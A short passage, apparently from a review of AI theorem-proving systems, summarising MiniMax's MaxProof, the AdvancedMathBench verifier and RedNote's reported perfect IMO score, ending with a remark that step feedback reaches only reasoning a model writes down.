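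*MaxProof* (Cheng, 2026) describes a similar system from the Chinese company MiniMax, whose M3 model learned to write, check and repair proofs. The developers designed the verifier mainly to avoid accepting wrong proofs, and the system picks its final proof in a tournament. It scored 35 of 42 on the 2025 IMO problems, the same as DeepSeekMath-V2, and 36 of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

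*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) presents a verifier trained in a similar way, with a reward for how well its analysis matches an expert's. It accepts a proof only if the proof passes all eight separate checks, because some checks may miss the decisive flaw. This pipeline reached an F1 score of 82.1 on proofs it was not trained on, well above GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to get a perfect score at the IMO, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

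Step feedback can reach only the reasoning that a model writes down, and models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning out.
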